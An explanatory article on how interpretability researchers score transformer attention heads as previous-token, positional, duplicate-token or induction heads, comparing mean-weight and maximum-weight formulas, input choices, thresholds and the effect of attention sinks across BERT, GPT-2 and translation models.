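# Attention scores for previous-token, positional and duplicate-token heads, and the inputs used to compute them

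## Attention patterns and what a head score measures

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It keeps a separate vector of numbers for each token, and only the attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. The largest models have thousands. Researchers studying how these models compute often start by roughly sorting the heads by where they attend: to the token just before, to a token at some other fixed distance, or to an earlier copy of the same token. They sort them using a head score, which measures how closely one head's attention, on one set of inputs, matches a pattern chosen beforehand.

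### From tokens to a table

A token may be a whole word or part of one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), whose models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, gives the example of the name "Ralph", which is one token with a space in front but splits into "R" and "alph" without it. So the previous token may be the previous word or only the first part of the current one, and two occurrences of a name count as copies only if the tokenizer split them the same way.

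From each token's vector a head computes a query, a key and a value. To settle how much position *i* takes from position *j*, the head multiplies the query at *i* with the key at *j* and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. The result is the attention logit. A function called the softmax then turns all the logits for position *i* into shares. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lightly adapted:

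$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(s_{iw})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the logit and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raise the largest logit to 5 and its weight climbs to 0.98. (Some papers and code libraries call the logits "attention scores", which is unlucky, because head scores use the weights, after the softmax.)

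The sum in the formula stops at *i* because a model trained to predict the next token must not have access to that token. A causal mask sets the logit of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. The head's attention pattern is the table of all the weights, with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. Every entry above the main diagonal is zero, and every row sums to one.

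The top rows are weak evidence about what a head does. In row 1, the token can attend only to itself, so that weight is always 1. A head that attends equally to every available token still gives the previous token half its attention in row 2 and a third in row 3.

The pattern is also only half of what a head does. Elhage and colleagues show that which tokens a head takes information from can be separated from what it copies from them. Queries and keys determine the pattern, and a different set of weights acts on the tokens the head attends to. Two heads with identical patterns can therefore write different things, but any score computed from the pattern alone will be the same for both.

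### Three stripes

The example input is four random tokens, such as *lamp, seven, blue, cart*, followed by an exact copy. The length of the repeated block is the period, p, which is 4 here. In the table below, P marks where a perfect previous-token head attends, D where a perfect duplicate-token head attends, and I where a perfect induction head attends, which is the token after the earlier copy of the current token. Dots mark the other cells the mask allows.

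| query ↓ / key → | 1 lamp | 2 seven | 3 blue | 4 cart | 5 lamp | 6 seven | 7 blue | 8 cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lamp | · | | | | | | | |
| 2 seven | P | · | | | | | | |
| 3 blue | · | P | · | | | | | |
| 4 cart | · | · | P | · | | | | |
| 5 lamp | D | I | · | P | · | | | |
| 6 seven | · | D | I | · | P | · | | |
| 7 blue | · | · | D | I | · | P | · | |
| 8 cart | · | · | · | D | I | · | P | · |

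Each letter forms a diagonal stripe. The offset is the distance back from the query to the key. The P stripe lies at offset 1, the D stripe at offset p and the I stripe at offset p − 1. The P stripe runs down the whole table, but the D and I stripes start where the copy begins, because there is nothing to match before that.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) used blocks of 100 random tokens, which puts the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction stripes at offsets 1, 100 and 99. One run of the model on such a sequence is enough to measure all three. The stripes are separate only if the block length p is at least 3. At p = 2 the induction stripe falls on top of the previous-token stripe, and at p = 1 the duplicate-token stripe does.

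Ordinary text rarely lines up like this. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) plots attention on the string "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", in which each "Dursley" splits into three tokens. A previous-token head still produces a steady line just under the main diagonal, but an induction head produces only short diagonal fragments, one for each pair of Dursleys, at a distance that depends on how far apart the two are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason for using random tokens in its definition of an induction head. In real text, a head might attend to an earlier word simply because that word would plausibly come next, whereas in a random sequence the repetition is the only basis for predicting the next token.

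### Why anyone wants the labels

A previous-token head attends to the token one step back. An induction head cannot work without one, at least in the usual design. Suppose the model has read "lamp seven" and now reads "lamp" again. An induction head should attend from the second "lamp" to "seven" and raise the probability of "seven" as the next token. But the attention logit depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares, and the token "seven" alone contains no information about the token before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about "lamp" into the vector at "seven", where the induction head can use it to compute its keys.

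The induction circuit needs two layers, and Olsson and colleagues never found induction heads in one-layer models. They changed the architecture so that each key was a learned blend of the key at its own position and the key one position earlier, which gave every head information about the previous token without an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change became markedly better at predicting tokens late in a long passage, as deeper models do but ordinary one-layer models do not.

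Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the same paper, reports a test of how well "attends to the previous token" describes a head. In two-layer attention-only models, his group replaced the previous-token head's attention pattern with a perfect stripe at offset 1. This recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the head would have caused, while a similarly idealised induction pattern recovered only about 65%. The previous-token label therefore describes the pattern almost completely in those small models, but this may not be true of every head with that label in a large model.

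Duplicate-token heads are best known for their role in indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. In this circuit, the duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 (layer 0, head 1 and layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) attend from the second "John" to the first. Later heads use this signal to suppress "John", which leaves "Mary". The induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 provide much the same signal by attending from the second "John" to the token after the first one, with help from the previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11.

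Wang and colleagues found these heads by replacing a head's output with its output on a different sentence and measuring how the prediction changed. They then checked the heads by computing attention scores on repeated random tokens. Of all 144 heads, L4H11 and L2H2 had the two highest previous-token scores. L3H0 and L0H1 were among the top three for duplicate-token scores, and the induction heads were among the top five for induction scores. This is decent evidence that these heads do the same thing on text other than sentences about Mary and John.

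Head scores are popular largely because they take much less computation than interventions. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time only in their small models because of the computation required, but they could score heads at every saved stage of training in all 34 of their models, up to 13 billion parameters. The curves show induction heads forming abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. People also use attention patterns to explore models. Tom Lieberum built an interactive viewer for every head in several public models and picked out likely induction heads, such as head 20 in layer 21 of GPT2-XL.

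### Where the spare attention goes

Since every row sums to one, a head always has to put its attention somewhere. When a token has no earlier copy, a duplicate-token head very often attends to the first position. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. It appears in the table as a bright column, which *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) calls a "vertical" pattern. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every text, and this token commonly becomes the sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to the BOS token.

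Attending to a sink can effectively switch a head off. Barbero and colleagues examined a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the BOS token otherwise. The value vector at the BOS position has a very small norm, so attending there adds almost nothing to the model's running state. On a text with few apostrophes, this head's average weight at offset 1 will be close to zero, even though it attends to the previous token when it is active.

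What makes a position a sink differs between models. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) measured an average attention weight of 0.563 on the first position in GPT-2 small. They averaged over layers 4 to 11 and used only the second half of each 40-token input, because early tokens have few positions to attend to. Erasing the token embedding at the first position left the average at 0.561, while replacing its positional embedding with that of position 2 cut it to 0.017. The sink in GPT-2 small therefore depends on the positional embedding and hardly at all on the token. In models trained with a BOS token, both position and token seem to matter. When *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the BOS token to the sixteenth position, a sink appeared there and another remained at the start. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes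 that sinks persist even on random sequences.

Sink attention mostly limits how high a head score can go. If more than half of a head's attention is on the first position, less than half is left for any stripe. Sink attention can also raise a score slightly. In the table above, one P cell (row 2) and one D cell (row 5) lie in the first column, so sink attention there counts as previous-token or duplicate-token attention. This hardly matters over hundreds of rows, but it would over eight.

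In a few recent models, the attention weights in a row can sum to less than one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models give each head an extra learned logit that is included in the softmax but belongs to no token. As *Heads of Security* (2026) describes, the model then discards that logit's share without rescaling the weights on real tokens. The extra logit does not always remove attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds them at the BOS token in GPT-OSS, and *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token stayed the main sink in some heads after a similar addition.

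### Models that can look ahead

The triangular attention table is specific to causal language models, such as the GPT family. The earliest studies of positional heads looked at encoders, which read a whole passage at once. BERT, an encoder Google released in 2018, learns by filling in blanked-out words and has no causal mask, so its heads can attend forwards as well as backwards. Heads in the encoder half of a translation model can too. The attention tables of these encoders are full squares, and each row still sums to one.

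An encoder can therefore have next-token heads, with a stripe just above the diagonal (offset −1), and its duplicate-token heads may attend to a later copy of the token. The baseline also changes, because a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the previous token the same small share in every row of an encoder's table, while in a causal model that share starts at a half and shrinks in later rows.

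Some causal models, including the larger ones of Olsson and colleagues, have local heads, which can attend only a fixed number of positions back. If a sequence repeats with a period longer than that window, a local head's duplicate-token weight is zero, even if the head would attend to a nearer copy.

### The same label, made differently

Whether a head counts as a "previous-token head" depends on the formula, input and cut-off used, and papers choose all three differently. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* used no formula. It plotted the attention patterns of the layer-0 heads on the Dursley string and looked for a reliable line below the diagonal, which it found in L0H0. The usual score is the mean attention weight at offset 1, but using it assumes that a head has a single target. Elhage and colleagues show a head in a one-layer model that attends to either the current token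 or the previous one. The mean at offset 1 captures only part of this behavior, while a formula that added offsets 0 and 1 would give the head a very high score.

The cut-off is even less well defined. Olsson and colleagues describe their measurements of induction heads as a continuum with a clear high-scoring group, and Wang and colleagues selected heads by rank. Neither approach gives a threshold for identifying previous-token heads in other models.

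*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* averages the attention weight at offset 1 over examples from the training data, while Wang and colleagues average it over repeated random tokens. The choice of input matters for L0H10 in GPT-2 small, though it may often make little difference. On the sentences about Mary and John, this head attends somewhat diffusely from the second "John" to the first, and Wang and colleagues call it a fuzzy duplicate-token head. It did not show up as one on random tokens. On web text, they found that it attended mostly to the current token, except when that token was a repeated name.

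## Scores for attention at a fixed offset

Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) were the first to report positional heads, which they found by eye. In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, they trained models to translate English into seven languages and plotted the encoders' attention patterns. Each encoder had 48 heads, too many to study one by one, so they concentrated on patterns with large weights that a person could interpret. Four patterns appeared across the models: attention to the word itself, the previous word, the next word and the end of the sentence. More heads attended to the word itself in the first layer than in later layers, where attention shifted towards the neighbouring words and the end of the sentence.

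Raganato and Tiedemann gave no formula for scoring attention at a fixed offset and did not count the heads that showed it. Most later studies used a formula. Most of these formulas either average the attention weight at a given offset or count how often the largest weight in a row falls at that offset. The two methods can give very different results for the same head.

### Averages and pictures

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured the average attention that each head in BERT put on the current, previous and next token. They ran the base-sized model, which has 144 heads, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens each. Most heads put little attention on the current token. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token. Five heads, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, did the same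 for the next token. A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens would put less than 1% on each, so these nine heads are far above chance.

Written out for one text of *N* tokens, the mean weight at offset Δ is

$$m_\Delta = \frac{1}{N-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{N} a_{i,\,i-\Delta}$$

with $a_{i,j}$ for the attention weight, as before. The sum starts at row Δ + 1 because earlier rows have no token that far back. Averaging $m_1$ over many texts gives the previous-token score. In an encoder Δ can also be −1, for the next token, and the sum then runs from the first row to the last but one. Papers on encoders often use the opposite sign, writing −1 for the previous token and +1 for the next.

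Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, went back to pictures but automated the sorting. They labelled about 400 attention patterns by hand as one of five types:

- vertical, mostly attention to BERT's special marker tokens
- diagonal, attention to the previous or next token
- a mixture of vertical and diagonal
- block, attention within one of two input sentences
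- heterogeneous, which covers everything else

They then trained a small image classifier on these labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled patterns, where 1 would mean no errors. In versions of BERT fine-tuned on various language tasks, it classed between 32% and 61% of patterns as heterogeneous, depending on the task. Most of the rest showed attention to neighbouring tokens, the special tokens or both.

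This classifier is coarser than an average for finding previous-token heads, because its diagonal class does not separate attention to the previous token from attention to the next. It also labels each head separately on each input, so the same head can be diagonal on one sentence and heterogeneous on another. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) criticises the earlier studies for relying on simple rules or human labels, which it considers error-prone and hard to scale, and clusters the heads without labels instead.

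*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) keeps more of the information by plotting, for each head, a histogram of the attention at every relative position. This amounts to computing the mean weight for all offsets at once. In the early layers, heads took in more from earlier tokens than from later ones. Three heads in layer 2 gave almost no attention to later tokens, even though BERT allows attention to them. The paper repeats the calculation on German and Arabic versions of BERT and concludes that the model tends to process text from left to right.

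### Counting the largest weight

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied encoders that translate English into Russian, German and French. They call a head positional if its largest weight falls at the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this position was always the previous or the next token. They do not argue for 90% in particular. Their rule sets a threshold on the maximum-weight frequency, which in the notation above is

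$$f_\Delta = \frac{1}{N-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j a_{i,j} = i-\Delta\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a row whose largest weight is at offset Δ, regardless of the size of that weight, and 0 for any other row.

Voita and colleagues reported the size of the largest weight separately. It averaged more than 0.8 for every positional head in every language pair. At most 10% of a head's rows have their largest weight somewhere other than its fixed offset, and those rows can contribute at most 0.1 to that average. The remaining rows must contribute at least 0.7, so each head's mean weight at its offset is at least 0.7. In these translation models, every head that qualifies by frequency therefore also passes Clark and colleagues' 50% mark for average weight.

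*Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar count to a model that summarises news articles. Baan and colleagues measured the proportion of steps, over 1,000 articles, at which a head's largest weight fell on a neighbouring token. For six heads, the proportion was 0.8 or higher for the preceding or following token. At least five decoder heads, which attend from the summary to the article, reached 0.7 for the token the model was generating or the tokens before or after it. They left out attention within the summary because the number of available tokens grows at each step, which complicates the measurement.

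Their description does not make clear whether the ratio adds the two neighbours together. If it does, a head that alternated between the previous and the next token could score 1.0, even though neither offset had the largest weight in more than half the rows. Voita and colleagues' rule would reject that head.

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also reports where the largest weight falls, in a small English–German model with two heads per layer. Both heads in the first encoder layer tended to put it within one or two tokens of the query. Decoder heads varied more, but most were still local on average. The paper then examines whether fixed local patterns could replace the learned ones. *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) explores the same idea by training translation models whose encoders use seven fixed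 patterns.

Some evidence already suggested that the learned positional heads were useful. Voita and colleagues ranked heads by tracing a prediction back to the parts of the network that contributed to it, and the positional heads were largely the ones near the top. They then continued training with a penalty on the number of heads in use. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model this way reduced its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points, and heads with clear positional or syntactic roles were the last to be removed.

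The summarisation results are harder to interpret. Baan and colleagues found that switching off any single head, apart from one trained to copy from the article, made no statistically significant difference to their main quality measure. But when they used Voita and colleagues' pruning method to remove 34 of the 64 heads, all the relative-position heads remained and made up almost half of those left. Perhaps the model can lose any one of these heads because the others compensate, but cannot lose the whole group. A second model, trained from a different random start, developed a similar number of relative-position heads but no head for place names like the first model's, so positional heads seem to form more dependably than some other kinds.

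### Two meanings of "confidence"

Two of the 2019 papers use "confidence" for different quantities. Voita and colleagues define a head's confidence as the average of its largest attention weight, whichever token receives it, excluding the end-of-sentence token. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) uses the term for the average weight that a positional head gives to the previous token, which is the same as the previous-token score. A head that always puts 0.9 of its attention on the rarest word in the sentence would have a confidence of 0.9 by the first definition and close to zero by the second.

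Correia and colleagues compared two ways of turning logits into weights by training English–German translation models with each. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so even a very focused head leaves a little attention on every token. The alternative, entmax, can set small weights to zero.

| Model | Previous-token heads | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3 | 93.5% |
| Entmax, same sparsity for every head | 3 | 94.4% |
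| Entmax, sparsity learned for each head | 4 | 95.9% |

Each model also had one next-token head, with a confidence of around 95%. The softmax heads were already close to 100%, and exact zeros raised the median by only a point or two. These figures are high compared with the 50% that Clark and colleagues used for BERT, but they are medians over three or four heads that Correia and colleagues had already identified as positional, without stating a cut-off.

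They also found a first-layer head that attends mostly to the current token, at offset 0. When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, however, this head often spreads its attention over two or three neighbouring pieces of the word. This lowers its mean weight at offset 0, even though the head keeps 99.09% of its attention within the current word. A score based on token offsets therefore only approximates the head's word-level pattern.

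### The average in causal models

Wang and colleagues scored the previous-token heads of GPT-2 small by the plain mean of the attention weights on the first diagonal below the main one. The formula is the same as for BERT, but the baseline is higher in a causal model because early tokens have few tokens to attend to. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens scores about 0.25 on a text of 8 tokens and 0.025 on a repeated random sequence like theirs, which has 200 tokens in total. A score of 0.2 therefore shows a clear preference for the previous token on a long prompt but not on a very short one.

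One way to avoid this is to ignore the early rows. In a 2024 study of stagewise development in transformers, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues measure only the attention weight from the last token of each synthetic sequence to the token before it. This gives one value per sequence, compared with nearly 200 for Wang and colleagues, so a stable average needs many more sequences. It also cannot show whether the head behaves differently earlier in the text.

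Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, extend the mean to any offset. They call a head slash-dominant at lag Δ if

$$\text{average slash score} = \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[m_\Delta(P)\big] \ge \kappa$$

Here $m_\Delta(P)$ is the mean weight at offset Δ on a prompt *P*, $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over prompts drawn from a chosen collection, and κ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The paper calls the weights "attention scores", but they are the values after the softmax. At Δ = 1 the average slash score is the previous-token score. The name "slash" comes from the slanting stripe that such a head produces.

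Cheng and colleagues wanted to explain how rotary position encoding, the usual way recent models represent position, produces these stripes. To find examples, they took 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a benchmark of long texts, and cut each to 6,000 tokens. They set κ to 0.1. Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all had heads that passed at offsets below 5. In the Qwen model, L18H7 passes at offset 0 and L1H3 at offset 2.

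With κ at 0.1, a head can count as slash-dominant at an offset while sending 90% of its attention elsewhere. It can also be slash-dominant at several offsets at once. The one-layer head that Elhage and colleagues described, which attends to either the current or the previous token, could count as slash-dominant at both 0 and 1, which arguably describes it better than either label alone.

When Cheng and colleagues lowered κ, they also found stripes at offsets above 1,000, with scores of around 0.001. Evenly spread attention would score about 0.0004 at an offset of 1,000 in a prompt of this length. The stripes appear in the averaged patterns, so they are probably real, but such a head gives only about a thousandth of its attention to that offset. It would be misleading to call it a positional head in the same sense as Correia and colleagues' heads, which give over 90%.

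### Two invented heads

Suppose a steady head gives the previous token a weight of 0.4 in every row and spreads the other 0.6 thinly over the rest of the text. An on-off head gives the previous token a weight of 1.0 in 60% of rows and 0 in the other 40%. Assume the text is long enough that the first few rows don't matter.

| Measure | Steady head | On-off head |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-weight frequency at offset 1 | 100% | 60% |
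| Largest weight at offset 1 in at least 90% of rows? | yes | no |
| Mean weight at offset 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mean weight above one half? | no | yes |
| Slash-dominant at lag 1 with κ = 0.1? | yes | yes |
| Average of the largest weight | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

The steady head is a perfect previous-token head when scored by frequency, while the on-off head fails. The on-off head scores higher by mean weight and is the only one of the two to pass the 50% mark. Both results are correct because frequency and mean weight measure different properties.

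The maximum-weight frequency ignores the size of the weight. In a row with 100 available tokens, a head could give the previous token 0.02 and each of the others a little less than 0.01. If it did this throughout a long text, the frequency would be 100%, even though 98% of the attention went to other tokens. It helps that Voita and colleagues give both figures, because a larger average weight rules this case out. The steady head could not be one of their heads, since its largest weight averages only 0.4.

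The mean weight doesn't show how the attention is distributed over rows. A mean of 0.6 could come from the on-off head, or from a head that gives the previous token exactly 0.6 every time. This matters for an induction circuit, where a later head needs to find a record of the previous token at the right position. The on-off head would leave a complete record at 60% of positions and none at the others, while the uniform 0.6 head would leave a record at every position, mixed with information from other tokens. A simple remedy is to also report the mean weight in only those rows where the previous token gets the largest weight, which is 1.0 for the on-off head and 0.6 for the uniform one.

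The last line of the table gives a range for the on-off head because the average of the largest weight depends on where attention goes in the other 40% of rows. The average is near 0.6 if attention spreads thinly in those rows, and 1.0 if it all goes to one token, such as the first. If that token is an end-of-sentence marker that the formula leaves out, the average is 0.6.

On-off behaviour is quite plausible. Clark and colleagues found that specialised heads in BERT often attend to the separator token [SEP] when their usual function does not apply. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while non-nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is a more extreme case.

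An attention sink can sharply lower a head's maximum-weight frequency without changing its mean weight at the offset. If the steady head instead gave 0.5 to the first position, 0.4 to the previous token and 0.1 to everything else, its mean weight at offset 1 would still be 0.4. Its maximum-weight frequency would drop from 100% to almost zero, because the sink would have the largest weight in nearly every row. Excluding the sink before finding the largest weight would bring the frequency back to 100%. Voita and colleagues exclude the end-of-sentence token when they compute confidence, but their statement of the 90% rule does not mention this exclusion. Anyone applying the rule to a model with a strong sink has to decide whether to exclude it, and this can change which heads qualify.

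### Neighbours and grammar

A fixed offset often coincides with a grammatical relation. In English an adjective usually comes just before its noun, so a next-token head will connect the two even if it is not sensitive to grammar. Raganato and Tiedemann converted each head's attention weights into a tree linking the words of a sentence, and compared it with the correct grammatical tree. The best head in most of their models scored 35 or 36 out of 100, and the best of all scored 38.9. A baseline that chained neighbouring words together in one direction scored 35.1. The higher-scoring trees mostly linked each word to the next one.

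Later studies used fixed offsets as a baseline. Clark and colleagues found a BERT head that correctly connects determiners such as "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always choosing the next word, so this head does more than attend to its neighbour. Their best head for nouns that modify other nouns scored 70.4%, compared with 70.2% for always choosing the next word, which is no evidence that the head tracks grammar. Voita and colleagues call a head syntactic only if its accuracy beats that of always choosing the most common offset for the relation by at least 10%.

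On natural text, a purely grammatical head can also look like a positional one, scoring fairly high at offset −1 because many of its targets are next to the query. A head that always found the noun for a determiner would attend to the next word in about half of those cases.

To compare attention with grammar, Clark and colleagues also had to convert weights between tokens into weights between words, because BERT's tokenizer split about 8% of the words in their data. They summed the attention going to the pieces of a word and averaged the attention coming from them. The mean converted weight at offset 1 is a previous-word score, which can differ from the previous-token score when a text contains many split words. Raganato and Tiedemann avoided this conversion by training their models on whole words.

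### A fixed distance or a fixed place

All the formulas so far measure how far back a token is from the query. Some heads instead attend to an absolute position, most often the first token, so their attention forms a vertical column in the table. A fixed-offset score is unsuitable for finding these heads because the distance to the first token changes with each row. The first token is 1 step back from row 2 and 49 steps back from row 50, so each stripe crosses the first column only once. On a text of 100 tokens, a head that always attended to the first token would have a previous-token score of 1/99, or about 0.01.

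At very large offsets the same head can look strongly positional. In a text of 100 tokens, the average slash score at lag 99 has a single entry, the attention from the last token to the first, and for this head it equals 1. At lag 90 there are ten entries, one of which is 1, so the score is 0.1 and the head counts as slash-dominant at κ = 0.1. Cheng and colleagues exclude all entries involving positions 1 to 4, which removes most of this artefact when the sink is at the start. The exclusion hardly changes a previous-token score on 6,000 tokens, since it affects only about five entries. It also does not recover the attention that went to a sink. That would require rescaling the remaining weights, which Cheng and colleagues do not describe doing.

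The natural score for a first-token head is the average down the column:

$$c_1 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} a_{i,1}$$

The figure of 0.563 that Ran-Milo and colleagues give for GPT-2 small is an average of this kind, restricted to later rows and taken over many heads. Kovaleva and colleagues used a version for a chosen token instead of a fixed position. They added up the attention from all positions to that token and divided by the length of the input. They tried this with nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words, expecting some of the vertical stripes to have a linguistic meaning. Almost all of the stripes were attention to [SEP] and to [CLS], the marker that BERT places at the start of every input. Attention tended to go more to [CLS] in earlier layers and to [SEP] in later ones.

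Clark and colleagues measured the same thing on Wikipedia text, where over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. A 128-token passage has two [SEP] tokens, so evenly spread attention would give them 1/64 in total. Not all of these columns are strictly positional. [SEP] moves with the length of the text, so a head that finds it every time must be responding to the token. [CLS] is always first, so attention to it could depend on the token or on the position.

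A head can produce a stripe and a column together, as in the mixed class of Kovaleva and colleagues. If the on-off head attends to the first token whenever it is not attending to the previous one, its mean weight at offset 1 is 0.6 and its column average for the first token is 0.4, which together account for all of its attention. A head that gave 0.6 to the previous token and 0.4 to the first in every row would have the same two averages, so one has to look at individual rows to distinguish the two heads.

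## Scores for attention to the same token

A duplicate-token head attends to earlier occurrences of the current token. Their position and offset depend on the text, so scoring the head requires the text as well as the attention pattern. Wang and colleagues simplified this by using a block of 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy, so that the earlier copy of each token in the second block is always 100 positions back.

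### One block, twice

For each token in the second half, they took the attention weight on its copy in the first half, and then averaged these weights:

$$D_{100} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=101}^{200} a_{i,\,i-100}$$

A head that always attends to the earlier copy scores 1, while one that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens scores about 0.007, so a score of 0.1 is well above chance. The sum covers only the second half, where every token has an earlier copy.

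The tokens in each block are drawn at random from all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens, so about one block in ten contains the same token twice by chance. A token in the second half can then have up to three earlier copies, but the formula counts only one. This affects so few rows that it hardly changes the score.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, repeated the measurement on 128 sequences. They used only token numbers 0 to 20,000, because GPT-2's higher-numbered tokens tend to be rarer. Some very rare tokens have poorly trained vectors, which could make it harder for a head to match two copies of the same token. Chance repeats are more common with the smaller pool, occurring in about one block in five, but they are still harmless.

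### Copies anywhere in a text

In ordinary text the earlier copies can be at any distance, and there may be several of them. Write $t_i$ for the token at position *i*, $C_i$ for the set of earlier positions with the same token, and *R* for the set of rows that have at least one such position. The general duplicate-token score is

$$D = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\;\sum_{j \in C_i} a_{ij}, \qquad C_i = \{\,j < i : t_j = t_i\,\}$$

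where $|R|$ is the number of rows in *R*. On a doubled block with no chance repeats, this gives the same result as the formula of Wang and colleagues. In code, a mask that compares every token with every other can pick out the cells to add up.

The inner sum adds the weights on all the copies. If a head gives 0.25 to each of four earlier copies, all of its attention goes to the same token, and the sum is 1.0. Averaging over the copies, or counting only the most recent one, would give 0.25 and make the head look weak. However, adding the weights means that common tokens collect more attention by chance. If ten of the 100 available tokens in a row are earlier commas, a head that spreads its attention evenly will give the commas a total of 0.1.

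### Which rows to count

The choice of denominator can change the score far more than any of this. For example, "the cat saw the dog and the bird" with a BOS token in front has nine positions if each word is one token. Only the second "the", at position 5, and the third, at position 8, have an earlier copy. On this input, we can compare a perfect duplicate-token head that attends to BOS whenever there is no earlier copy with a head that spreads its attention evenly.

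| Head | Mean over all nine rows | Mean over the two rows with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect duplicate-token head | 0.222 | 1.000 |
| Evenly spread head | 0.050 | 0.225 |

The perfect head gives copies a weight of 1 in two rows and 0 in the other seven, so its mean over all nine rows is 2/9, or about 0.22. The evenly spread head gives copies 1/5 in row 5 and 2/8 in row 8, so its mean over those two rows is 0.225. A score of about 0.22 on this sentence could therefore come from either head, depending on whether the mean covers all nine rows or only those two.

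When the average covers all rows, no head can score higher than the share of rows whose token appeared earlier in the text. This limit is 2/9 here, one half on a doubled block, and zero on a text with no repeated tokens. A perfect previous-token head, averaged the same way, scores 8/9 on the same sentence. A cut-off of 0.4 for both scores would therefore accept that head but exclude every duplicate-token head on this sentence.

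Averaging over *R* avoids this problem, and Wang and colleagues do this by counting only the second half. It requires skipping any text without repeats, because the score is then zero divided by zero, and recording it as zero would bring the original problem back. The all-rows average is still useful for measuring how much of a head's attention goes to copies on a given kind of text, which depends on both the head and how repetitive the text is.

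The tokenizer also affects which rows have a copy. GPT-2 uses different tokens for "the" with and without a space in front, and the first word after BOS has no space. The second "the" would therefore have no earlier copy and the third would have one, so the perfect head's all-rows score would fall to 1/9. Its score over rows with a copy would still be 1.

Even with the better denominator, the average depends on which tokens repeat. In the example, both rows with a copy are for "the", so a head that responded only to repeated names, as L0H10 seems to do on web text, would score close to zero. On ordinary prose, it helps to report separate scores for names, other words and punctuation, because otherwise a few very common tokens can make up much of *R*.

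### The same token or the same distance?

When a block of 100 tokens is followed by a copy of itself, "the same token" and "100 positions back" describe the same cell in every row. $D_{100}$ is therefore the mean weight at offset 100, written $m_{100}$ for positional heads. A head that always attended 100 positions back, whatever the tokens were, would score 1.

When a sequence is copied exactly, matching positions also have the same preceding tokens. A head that attends to an earlier position with the same *preceding* token would therefore also score close to 1. Heads in layer 0 cannot do this, but heads in later layers could, using the output of a previous-token head.

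Neither possibility is likely to have misled Wang and colleagues about L0H1 and L3H0, since both heads also attend from the second "John" to the first in the sentences about Mary and John. Judging by their 15 templates, the two mentions are roughly 6 to 12 tokens apart and follow different words or punctuation marks, so neither a fixed offset of 100 nor a match on the preceding token can explain that attention.

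It also seems unlikely that many heads attend strongly to a fixed, distant offset. The stripes that Cheng and colleagues found beyond offset 1,000, in larger models, held only about a thousandth of a head's attention. This doesn't rule such heads out, and anyone who labels a head from only one period is assuming that it isn't one of them.

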